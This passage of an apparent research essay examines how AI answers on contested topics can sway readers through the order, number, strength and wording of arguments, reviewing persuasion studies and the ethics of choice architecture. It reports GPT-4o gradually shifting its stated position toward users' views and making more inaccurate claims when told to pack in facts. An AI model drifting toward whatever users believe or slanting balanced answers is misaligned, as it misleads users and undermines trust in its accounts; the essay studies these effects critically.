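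Two recent experiments with AI-written material come closer, although neither varied the order of opposing views within a single answer. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products sold on Amazon, followed by an AI summary of the customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in one order or the other. The summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had similar influence whether they came first or second.

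That experiment was about garbage bags and cameras, not political disputes. Participants also rated each product after every new piece of information, which a chatbot user wouldn't normally do. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of belief change which predicts that order effects depend partly on whether people update their judgement step by step or only at the end.

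*From SERPs to Sound* (2026) also found order effects, in this case when people encountered search results and AI-generated podcasts on controversial topics one after the other. As with the product reviews, these effects involved the order of two separate sources.

Order probably has a small effect on people who read a short answer to the end, in a direction that varies with the reader and the situation. The effect is probably larger when the topic is unfamiliar or the answer is so long that people stop reading halfway.

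### Which side models put first

Even if the order of the sides reliably influences readers, it would steer them toward one side overall only if models tended to put the same side first. There appears to be no published count of which side models usually put first on contested policy questions, although a Princeton audit recorded who was named first in AI answers.

The wording of the question may influence which side comes first, as it may have in OpenAI's sample reply. If models generally start with the case for whatever the question proposes, supporters of a change would usually come first and defenders of the status quo last. Someone who asked whether taxes on the wealthy should be cut would see the sides in the opposite order from someone who asked whether they should be raised. This pattern would favour one side overall only if most people phrased the question the same way, and a developer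 could remove it by randomising the order.

For assistants that search the web, the order in which the model receives its sources may also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that AI summaries of several articles resembled the first article most closely, whatever its stance. The model tended to adopt the first article's vocabulary and argument structure. A search engine's ranking could therefore influence an answer even if the user never sees the search results.

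*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no such pattern when GPT-5-mini and a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, summarised collections of 500 and 1,000 public comments. Comments near the start were not consistently better represented than those near the end. The findings may be compatible, because a long article gives the model a structure to copy, unlike a single comment among hundreds. Both studies measured how closely a summary matched its sources, so neither can show which view the summary itself put first.

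## Do length, wording and the strength of arguments tip a two-sided answer?

Even if a developer chose which views an AI answer includes and randomized their order, one side might still get more arguments, stronger ones or more confident wording. Psychologists have studied these differences for decades, but mostly in messages that argue openly for one side. Newer experiments on AI-written arguments usually have the same limitation, because the researchers told the models to persuade people.

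### More arguments or better ones

In 1984 the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published an experiment that separated the number of arguments in a message from their quality. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university. *top 10 reasons*, a later paper on persuasion, quotes one strong argument, that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. It also quotes a weak one, that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

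According to a Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, Petty and Cacioppo varied the students' motivation to think by telling some that the exam would start the following year and others that it would start in ten years, when they would presumably have left. In the ten-year group, nine arguments persuaded students more than three did, and quality made no clear difference. Students who might have to take the exam responded to quality instead, so extra arguments helped the case if they were strong and hurt it if they were weak.

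In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo argue that people judge a message in one of two ways. Those with the motivation and ability to think about it compare its arguments with what they already know. Others look for a shortcut. Length can serve as one because good cases are often long, and Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, call this the rule that "length implies strength". Careful readers don't rely on this rule, and each poor argument gives them another reason to disagree.

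Other experiments fit this division less neatly. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments and told some of them that they would later discuss the topic. Six arguments persuaded that group more than two did. The number of arguments made no difference to the less involved group, who responded to how likeable the author seemed. A 1987 experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant overall effect of number. Chatbots rarely produce arguments as bad as the racial discrimination one, so the moderate arguments in the 1987 experiment may be the closest match to those in an AI answer.

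Lengthening one side to match the other can make it less persuasive. Suppose an editor expands the case for taxing the wealthy by adding the weak argument that a visible gesture would improve public mood. A hurried reader might find the longer case more impressive. But a later experiment on the same exam topic found that adding weak arguments to strong ones made a message less persuasive to highly involved readers, so a careful reader might find the case for the tax weaker than before.

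### Factual claims in AI text

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes AI-written arguments persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which the researchers had instructed to persuade them using one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction.

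Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its uncertainty range ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions they tested. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the difference, because telling a model to use more facts may also change its tone or the structure of its arguments.

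In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made some AI persuaders write about as much as a human debater, roughly 50 words per message, and wait about a minute and a half before replying. In their first experiment, without these limits, AI replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. The limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive and eliminated its advantage over champion debaters who had practised against it. Because the limits reduced length and speed together, the result can't show how much of the loss came from length.

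The same debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation after practice, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have added about half a point, which is too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

The number of facts on each side could tip a balanced answer. Suppose an assistant with web search cited five figures against a tax and one in favour. At 0.30 points per figure, the four extra figures would shift opinion against the tax by about 1.2 points. This is only an illustration, because the original participants heard one side from a model that was trying to persuade them. A model can also persuade without a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies that the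 message alone shifted opinion by about 7 points.

The side with more facts may not have more accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have made it more persuasive, because telling another model to make up information did not make that model significantly more persuasive.

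### Strong arguments against weak ones

The experiments described so far gave people only one side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when people meet both. They used *frames*, which present an issue in terms of one consideration. In one experiment, students and other adults gave their opinions on a plan to limit urban sprawl. Other people had already rated how effective possible frames were. Protecting open space was a strong frame in favor of the plan, and the plan's economic cost was a strong frame against it. A weak frame against it was that voters didn't know enough to decide such questions.

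Two opposing strong frames largely cancelled each other out. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong side, and repeating the weak frame didn't make up for its weakness. In some comparisons, the weak frame left people more favourable to the other side. A second experiment, on whether an extremist group had the right to hold a rally, also found that strength mattered more than repetition.

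This suggests that two 60-word paragraphs can be far from equal. If one side gets the revenue argument and the other gets a vague worry about "unintended consequences", restating the worry in three ways won't balance the answer.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that Petty and Cacioppo counted a message as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts in people who considered it, whether or not its arguments were sound. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe objected that this definition protects their theory from being disproved. If a "strong" message failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would conclude that it hadn't been strong, not that the theory was wrong. The most convincing argument for a view may also be misleading, so an instruction for an AI to present each side's strongest arguments is ambiguous unless "strongest" is defined as either most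 convincing or soundest.

### When a weak version is worse than silence

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire compared resistance to persuasion with resistance to disease. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off the real one. In 1961 McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis showed that weakened arguments can protect beliefs in a similar way. People who had first encountered weakened arguments against a position they held were less affected by a strong attack on it later (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023).

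Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, give the usual explanation of why this works. A weak attack makes people realise that their position is open to challenge, which motivates them to think and talk about it and so strengthens their defences. The attack has to be mild because a strong one might change their minds.

An AI answer could have this effect by accident. Suppose it tells a supporter of higher taxes that "some people feel the rich already pay enough" and adds that the rich would still have plenty left. If she later reads a careful article about how much of the total tax bill the rich pay, she may treat its argument as an objection she has already dealt with. She would not have had that ready-made reply if the answer had left the objection out, so the brief mention could hurt the opponents' view more than omitting it would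 have.

Inoculation protects a position someone already holds, so it shouldn't affect a reader who has no opinion on the tax. McGuire also began with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Most people with a firm view on taxes have heard objections before, and another weak one may add little to their resistance. Researchers have since tested inoculation on controversial subjects, but an ordinary two-sided AI answer isn't written to protect a belief, as inoculation messages are.

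### "However" and "critics respond"

Persuasion researchers divide two-sided messages into *refutational* ones, which raise opposing arguments and answer them, and *nonrefutational* ones, which only mention them. O'Keefe compared both kinds with one-sided messages in a meta-analysis. It pooled the results of 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

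O'Keefe found that on topics other than advertising, refutational messages, which answer the objections they mention, were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided messages. Nonrefutational messages, which mention objections without answering them, were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis found the same ranking. The differences are small, as they usually are between ways of presenting a message. Across 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, the typical average effect was equivalent to about 0.2 standard deviations, and the option that worked better on average could still do worse in a particular case.

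The headline claim that balanced arguments are more persuasive thus applies to arguments that end up on one side. A balanced answer can take this form without endorsing anything. For example, it might say, "Supporters say the tax would pay for schools. Critics respond that the rich would move their money abroad, so the tax would raise very little." If the answer stops there, the critics' rebuttal goes unanswered, and the answer has the structure of a refutational message against the tax. Adding "Supporters reply that few rich people have left after past increases" would reverse the advantage.

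"However" can also introduce a competing consideration instead of a refutation. If the second sentence were "However, opponents worry about lower investment", the claim about schools would go unchallenged, and readers would have to weigh the two considerations against each other. Most of the opposing points in OpenAI's sample reply on taxing the wealthy are of this kind. The last one comes closest to a refutation, because the first argument in favour was revenue for public services, and money in a tax haven produces less of it.

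O'Keefe's results may not carry over to AI answers, because he studied messages meant to persuade. Readers of an AI answer may see the critics' response as another opinion rather than as the answer's conclusion.

An experiment with AI debaters also suggests that the side that replies has an advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one format, the second debater could read and attack the first debater's argument in the same round. The judge was another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it significantly favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings. The second debater also had the last word, so the advantage might have come from position as well as rebuttal. Human readers might react differently.

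### Attribution, hedges and loaded terms

The same two predictions about a tax can appear in the same order and still give different impressions:

- "Economists warn that the tax would drive investment abroad, while activists claim that it would pay for better schools."
- "Business lobbyists claim that the tax would drive investment abroad, while economists expect it to pay for better schools."

Both sentences could be accurate, because economists disagree about taxes and each prediction has supporters outside the profession. But the first presents the tax's opponents as experts, while the second presents its supporters that way. The verbs reinforce this, since "warn" suggests that the danger is real and "claim" suggests that the speaker might be wrong.

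Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that such labels matter most to people who aren't thinking hard about the arguments, because the source of a claim gives them a shortcut for judging it. They add that people may trust a speaker who seems to argue against their own interests. The same argument for the tax could therefore be more convincing if it is attributed to "some millionaires" rather than "some campaigners".

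Hedges can be as uneven as attributions. "The tax will reduce investment, though it might help fund schools" presents one prediction as settled and the other as a possibility. Sometimes the evidence justifies that difference, and removing it would mislead readers. It is a problem when the two claims have similar support but only one is hedged.

Loaded terms imply a judgement. American opponents of the estate tax call it the "death tax", and an answer that uses either name throughout has adopted one side's vocabulary. In experiments within the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". The two phrases may bring different programmes to mind, so tone may not explain the whole gap.

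Grammar can also determine who gets blamed. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for criticism of Christianity and, separately, of Islam. The model attributed harms to Christianity, its institutions and its teachings, but in the reply about Islam it blamed the laws of some countries, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations. Both requests were one-sided, but the same contrast could appear between two paragraphs of a balanced answer.

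These studies don't show how much a biased verb or an extra "might" sways someone who reads both sides in an AI answer. A single word probably has very little effect, but wording may matter more when several choices favour the same side, as the labels and verbs do in each of the two sentences about investment and schools.

### Do models argue one side better?

Uneven arguments push readers in a consistent direction only if the same side keeps getting the stronger ones. No published study appears to have asked models for both sides of many policy questions and had people compare how convincing the two cases were. The study by Stray and colleagues came close. It found that liberals and conservatives approved of GPT-5.4's balanced answers about equally, but people can approve of an answer that treats their side fairly and still find the other side's case more convincing.

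The debate experiment offers indirect evidence. Before the debates, Carro and colleagues repeatedly asked each of the four models which side of each question it favoured. All four did better when they defended that side. But when a version of GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it usually preferred those against the side that model had favoured. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

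These results may conflict because the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had its own leanings on the questions. When both debaters wrote at the same time, Haiku gave the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating or the order in which it read their arguments. If Haiku's leanings matched the debaters' own views, those views would tend to win even with worse arguments. So the experiment doesn't establish that models write better arguments for the side they favour.

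Studies with human participants have found that models are more persuasive when they argue for a proposition than when they argue against it. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), people moved by an average of 0.96 points on an agreement scale when the model argued for a statement and 0.63 when it argued against one. The topics included statements for and against the same practices, such as allowing anti-ageing therapies and restricting them, so the difference is not simply an advantage for supporters of change. People may find it easier to move towards agreement with any statement they are shown.

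*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on two policy issues. All four had roughly twice as much effect when they argued for the policy, the more liberal position, as when they argued against it. The chatbots argued against each participant's existing view, so different people heard the liberal and conservative cases. The gap may mean that the liberal arguments were stronger, or that the people who heard them were easier to persuade.

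Models also reuse the same arguments. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared AI-written essays with human ones from 195 New York Times debates. On questions with two clear sides, the AI essays supported the proposition 56% of the time, compared with 50% for the human essays, and took a strong stance less often. The difference in variety was much larger, with about 65% of the human writers' main arguments unique within their debate, compared with 3% of the models'. If the argument that models usually choose for one side is weak, someone who asks several chatbots may get that same weak argument from each.

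## Do AI answers that are not written to persuade change readers' views?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a model to change people's minds. But someone who asks a chatbot about a strike in 1919 usually just wants to know what happened. The most relevant experiment found that a 2024 model's accounts of two little-known events could move readers' opinions slightly, compared with reading Wikipedia. No published experiment appears to have shown the same for an answer that sets out both sides of a contested question.

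### Writing assistants and voters

Some of the first evidence came from writing software. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant the researchers set up to favour one answer. The assistant influenced the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and shifted the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

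The same group later ran two more experiments with over 2,500 people, on topics that included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, argues that small effects matter when many people use the same model, because 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could decide an election. Unlike people reading an answer, participants who accepted a suggested sentence were putting the opinion into their own posts, which may have made them more likely to adopt it.

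In these experiments the researchers chose the slant, but in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) Yujin Potter and colleagues examined whether models' existing political leanings can influence voters. According to the summary in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), American voters' declared support shifted by 3.9 percentage points after five exchanges with a chatbot. Such a shift is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some people answer differently when asked the same question twice.

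University of Washington researchers studied chatbots with a known bias. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that these chatbots could nudge both Democrats and Republicans towards views they had opposed. This finding doesn't show how biased ordinary AI answers are.

### A strike and a student protest

Shu and colleagues tested AI answers written without instructions to favour a side. Their 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days in February 1919, and a 1968 campaign in which student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front called for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

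Each participant read either Wikipedia's accounts or one of three versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions based on survey data, and it wrote from those perspectives. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice causes. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events:

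| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 more liberal | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 more liberal | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | 0.11 more conservative | 0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the results were similar for each event. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

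A gap of 0.10 points would result if one reader in ten moved a full point, say from moderate to somewhat liberal, and nobody else moved. Both averages are close to the midpoint between moderate and somewhat liberal, so Shu and colleagues make the gap sound larger than it is when they describe it as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning towards a somewhat liberal one.

The exact size of the effect is also uncertain. If the four groups were about equal, each had roughly 480 readers, which would give the experiment a little under a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.14 standard deviations. When small experiments find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate it.

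The results by readers' politics add to the uncertainty. The liberal summaries moved all three groups by similar amounts (0.21 points for liberals, 0.18 for moderates and 0.19 for conservatives), so conservatives didn't react against them. The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservative readers, who moved 0.17 points further in a conservative direction.

The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. A further analysis moderately favoured no effect over some effect in each group. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the average effect must be zero if the effect is zero in every group. Most likely, each group was too small to reveal such a slight shift. Still, the finding about default summaries is less secure than the finding about deliberately liberal ones.

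Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise many events similar to these two, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Its default summaries tended to frame those events in a liberal way too, with or without the instruction to write as a historian and teacher. The researchers didn't test these extra summaries on readers.

### What the comparison with Wikipedia leaves open

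Wikipedia is a sensible comparison because many people would otherwise have read it, but it isn't neutral. Rozado (2024), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had an OpenAI model rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mentioned any of 1,628 political terms. Passages that mentioned right-of-centre public figures tended to be rated somewhat more negative than those that mentioned left-of-centre ones. The model may have been politically biased itself, and the report doesn't show how Wikipedia treats strikes or student protests.

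The experiment measures the difference between GPT-4o's default summaries and Wikipedia's accounts of the two events, so it can't show which were fairer. If Wikipedia's accounts already leaned liberal, the summaries were further from neutral than the 0.10 points suggest, but a conservative lean in those accounts would explain some of the gap.

The texts may also have differed in how easy they were to absorb. Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past*, tested factual recall, apparently with the same participants. People who read an AI summary answered more questions correctly than people who read Wikipedia, whether or not the summary was politically slanted. Perhaps readers of the default summaries became slightly more sympathetic to strikers because they had learned more about the strike. If so, a clear and fair account could have produced some of the effect.

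The framing of the liberal and conservative summaries must have mattered. The same model wrote both, and clarity can't explain why they moved readers in opposite directions, leaving the two average views 0.31 points apart. But framing here covers several choices. A liberal summary might have included a fact about working conditions that the conservative one left out, or both might have included it in different words. To separate selection from wording, researchers would have to keep the facts the same and change only the language, or change the facts and keep the style of language the same.

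GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones differ widely in how they answer by default, so the 0.10 points can't be generalized to all AI answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test in which most chatbots gave mainly left-leaning positions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, leaned left on many topics but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights.

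The texts were also narratives, and a narrative can favour the strikers just by following them through the story. A two-sided answer has to give the other side its own paragraph, which might weaken the effect but might also make readers less suspicious of any remaining lean. The experiment provides no evidence on either possibility.

### A one-sided summary on a balanced page

An experiment on search engines comes closer to isolating the effect of emphasis. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. The raw milk page, for example, included a result about protection against childhood asthma,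 one about dangerous bacteria and one about state laws on sales.

One group saw only these results. For the other groups, the researchers added a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summary, with instructions to highlight only the benefits or only the harms. Under the heading "AI Overview", it listed one side's claims from the results already on the page, so it gave readers no new information.

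Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales. The benefit summaries made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the group without a summary, and the harm summaries made them 0.40 points less favourable. These shifts equal 0.25 and 0.27 standard deviations, close to the effect of the deliberately liberal history summaries.

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that the summaries also influenced what people intended to do and which policies they supported. They base that conclusion on tests that pool the two kinds of summary, an approach they adopted after registering a different plan. When analyzed separately, the harm summaries moved intentions by 0.35 points and policy views by 0.34. The benefit summaries moved them by 0.15 and 0.06, shifts that could both have been due to chance.

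Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms. Only the difference for harms was significant by itself. Placement had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. These results concern the summary's position among the search results, so they don't show which side should come first within an answer.

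About a fifth of the participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. Leaving them out didn't change the pattern of results. Participants spent similar amounts of time on the page with and without a summary, so longer reading probably doesn't explain the shifts.

The slant came from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment shows what a one-sided summary can do, not how often everyday AI summaries are slanted. No group read a balanced summary, which might have left attitudes unchanged or might have shifted them if readers found one side's points more convincing.

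The page was also unlike a real search, because participants hadn't chosen the question and couldn't click on the results. People who open some of the links might rely less on the summary. Xu and colleagues say they have since run a study with clickable results.

Even so, extra emphasis on one side moved readers in the experiment, although they had both sides' claims on the same screen. That bears directly on a common defence of slanted answers, that the reader can see the other side's case. An assistant that gives a balanced list of six sources but summarises only three of them might have a similar effect.

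### Conversations

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict these findings, reporting that people's opinions barely shifted after a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each of 266 American adults a topic from a list of 50, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group talked to GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. A second group did the same with a version of GPT-4o that had personal information about them. The control group read a single statement and could search the web.

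People who talked to the standard chatbot changed their ratings on a five-point scale by 0.122 points more than the control group did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.484). For the personalised chatbot, the difference was 0.179 points, which also wasn't significant.

However, the researchers had told GPT-4o to start by arguing against whatever the participant believed, and the control group also read a statement opposing their view. The study therefore compared a persuasive conversation with a persuasive written statement, and it provides little evidence about answers that aren't meant to persuade.

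Jiang and colleagues also measured how far each person's view moved, regardless of direction. Suppose everyone in the chatbot group moves one point towards the chatbot's position, while half of the control group moves one point up and the other half one point down. The chatbot has shifted its group's average by one point and the statement hasn't shifted the control group's average, but the average amount of change is one point in both groups. Finding no difference on this measure therefore can't rule out a consistent shift towards the chatbot's position.

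The experiment was also small. Its margin of error runs from about 0.22 points less change than in the control group to 0.46 points more, which easily includes effects as large as those of the history summaries. The paper gives the analysed sample as 259, but its group sizes add up to 249.

The clearer result is that GPT-4o's own position moved by about 1.2 points on the same scale, mostly towards the participant's. In one exchange, the chatbot had been arguing against schools requiring students to volunteer. When the participant described coming to love volunteering only because school had required it, the chatbot replied that the story showed how a rule could spark a passion. Participants noticed that the chatbot's position moved but underestimated how much. If an assistant gives way like this in everyday use, a conversation that starts with a balanced answer could gradually shift towards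 what the user already thinks.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that presented arguments from both sides with one that always opposed the user and one that always agreed. The 83 participants each talked to one of these chatbots to prepare for an online discussion, then discussed the topic with another person by text. People who had talked to the opposing chatbot were significantly more likely to change their opinion than people who had talked to either of the others.

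That comparison doesn't show how often a balanced answer changes someone's mind. The experiment was small, and some participants may have changed their minds because of the person they talked to afterwards. Song and colleagues used the balanced chatbot as their baseline and don't describe a group without a chatbot. A control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as travel in *DeliberationBench* (2026), would have shown how many people change their opinion anyway. Even then, counting the people who changed their minds wouldn't show whether the balanced chatbot pushed them towards one side, because equal numbers could have moved each way.

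### Familiar topics and lasting effects

Karell, senior author on the history study, didn't expect a short summary to have much effect. He told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the summaries probably had an effect because few participants knew the events. He thinks summaries of the September 11 attacks or the 2021 riot at the US Capitol would probably have made no difference, since many people already have firm views about those events.

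The search experiment partly supports this. The benefit summaries influenced attitudes more among people who said they knew little about the topic, but the harm summaries' effect on attitudes didn't depend on familiarity. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced those ratings. The attitudes of people who generally trusted AI more also moved further towards the benefit summaries.

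If Karell is right, default answers, like ballot order, matter most on subjects people know little about, such as a foreign conflict they are reading about for the first time.

None of these experiments shows how long the effects last, and a shift of 0.10 points might disappear by the next day. Shu et al., Xu et al. and Jiang et al. all describe asking for opinions right after the text or conversation, and half of the participants in the search experiment finished the study in under five minutes.

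Karell told Dolan that small effects could accumulate over many uses of a chatbot but that this needs more research. Multiplying 0.10 by the number of questions someone asks would be a poor way to estimate the total effect, because a tenth summary with the same lean may add little to the first nine, and the person will also hear from friends, newspapers and other websites in between. But a reader who asks the same assistant about every unfamiliar topic may rarely come across a different framing.

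The table compares the main experiments. Their effects are on different scales, so the numbers in different rows aren't directly comparable.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect | Choice it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia or GPT-4o's default summary | 0.10 points more liberal (of 5) | None |
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia or a deliberately slanted summary | 0.21 points more liberal or 0.11 more conservative (of 5) | None, since selection and wording could both differ |
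| Xu and colleagues | One-sided summary or no summary on a balanced page | 0.38 points towards benefits or 0.40 towards harms (of 6) | Mostly emphasis |
| Jiang and colleagues | Opposing chatbot or opposing statement | 0.12 points more change in any direction (of 5), not significant | None |
| Song and colleagues | Balanced, opposing or agreeing chatbot | Opinion change more likely with the opposing chatbot than with the other two | None |
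| Jakesch and colleagues | Which side a writing assistant favoured | Writers' opinions shifted | None |

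## When is this influence objectionable?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether euthanasia should be legal. The answer first gives the case for legalisation in 60 words, citing relief from suffering and the right to decide about one's own death. It then gives the case against in another 60, citing pressure on old and disabled people and the danger of mistaken diagnoses, and ends without taking a side. Everyone who asks gets the two cases in that order.

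Suppose also that readers are slightly less favourable to legalisation when the case against it comes last than when it comes first. The research on order doesn't establish this effect. Even people who agreed that it existed could disagree about whether anyone had done something wrong.

### The argument that no arrangement is neutral

The developer can reply that one case has to come last, and that if it were the case for legalisation, opponents could make the same complaint. Every available order influences readers somewhat, so influence alone can't be what makes an order objectionable.

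Behavioural economists made this argument long before chatbots. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, describe a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers choose. She has to display the food in some order, so she can pick the one she thinks is best for customers, pick one at random, or pick the one that will make them as obese as possible.

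Employers face the same problem with pension plans. In one study that Thaler and Sunstein cite, enrolling new employees automatically unless they opted out raised initial participation from 49% to 86%. Employers can't avoid influencing enrollment by making every employee choose explicitly, because that rule also affects how many people join. Thaler and Sunstein later called this kind of design *choice architecture*.

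Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. By neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that a moderate view is still a political position and that taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Andrew Hall, who co-led the experiment on Japanese party recommendations, worries that neutral chatbots could inadvertently reinforce the status quo, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In a country that bans euthanasia, for example, an answer that changes nobody's mind does nothing to threaten the ban.

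Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they don't conclude that developers may do as they like. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is even-handed but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view is fairer to each side, but it can overwhelm readers and make weak views look credible.

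In a test of several models on questions of political opinion, 99.3% of GPT-4o's responses were labeled as presenting the range of reasonable views. The label doesn't record how a response arranged those views, so the euthanasia answer could receive it every time.

### Unavoidable influence can still be chosen badly

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers the inevitability argument with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that Jones had to bump into some people doesn't excuse his doing this on purpose.

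In *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015), Sunstein says it is pointless to object to choice architecture as such, but he accepts that particular arrangements can be wrong. For example, he criticises an imaginary rule that would count voters as supporting the incumbent unless they said otherwise.

The cafeteria is also an imperfect model for the euthanasia answer. The director can aim at her customers' health, which most of them presumably want, but people don't agree in the same way about which direction to push readers on euthanasia. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend arranging the food at random, but a random order looks sensible for the cases for and against euthanasia. Each reader might still be influenced by whichever case came last, but the effects would roughly cancel out across readers. So even if every answer has some influence, a developer can avoid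 pushing everyone the same way through order, though selection and wording are harder to randomise.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that the lack of a designer does not excuse an arrangement once someone can reliably predict the effects of each option, including the effects of changing nothing. If they are right, a developer who can make such predictions about the order of an answer can't defend it by saying that nobody designed it. In their example, a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, arranges the food with full knowledge of how it will affect customers. She loses her job after customers protest, and the remaining staff recreate nearly the same layout by accident. Her successor, James, knows exactly what the layout does and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think any complaint customers have against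 Carolyn applies equally to James.

Critics of nudging distinguish deliberate arrangements from accidental ones, because only a deliberate arrangement makes people's choices depend on someone else's will. The condition that the arranger can reliably predict the effect is also hard to meet. No published experiment has tested the order of views within a chatbot's answer, so developers may be more like cafeteria staff who put out food without knowing how the layout will affect what people choose. But a company with millions of users could run that experiment fairly easily, so not knowing the effect is a weak excuse.

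### Four tests for the euthanasia answer

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but they don't agree on how to define it. Four of the features they discuss could apply to the euthanasia answer: intention, bypassing reason, concealment, and departure from what the evidence warrants.

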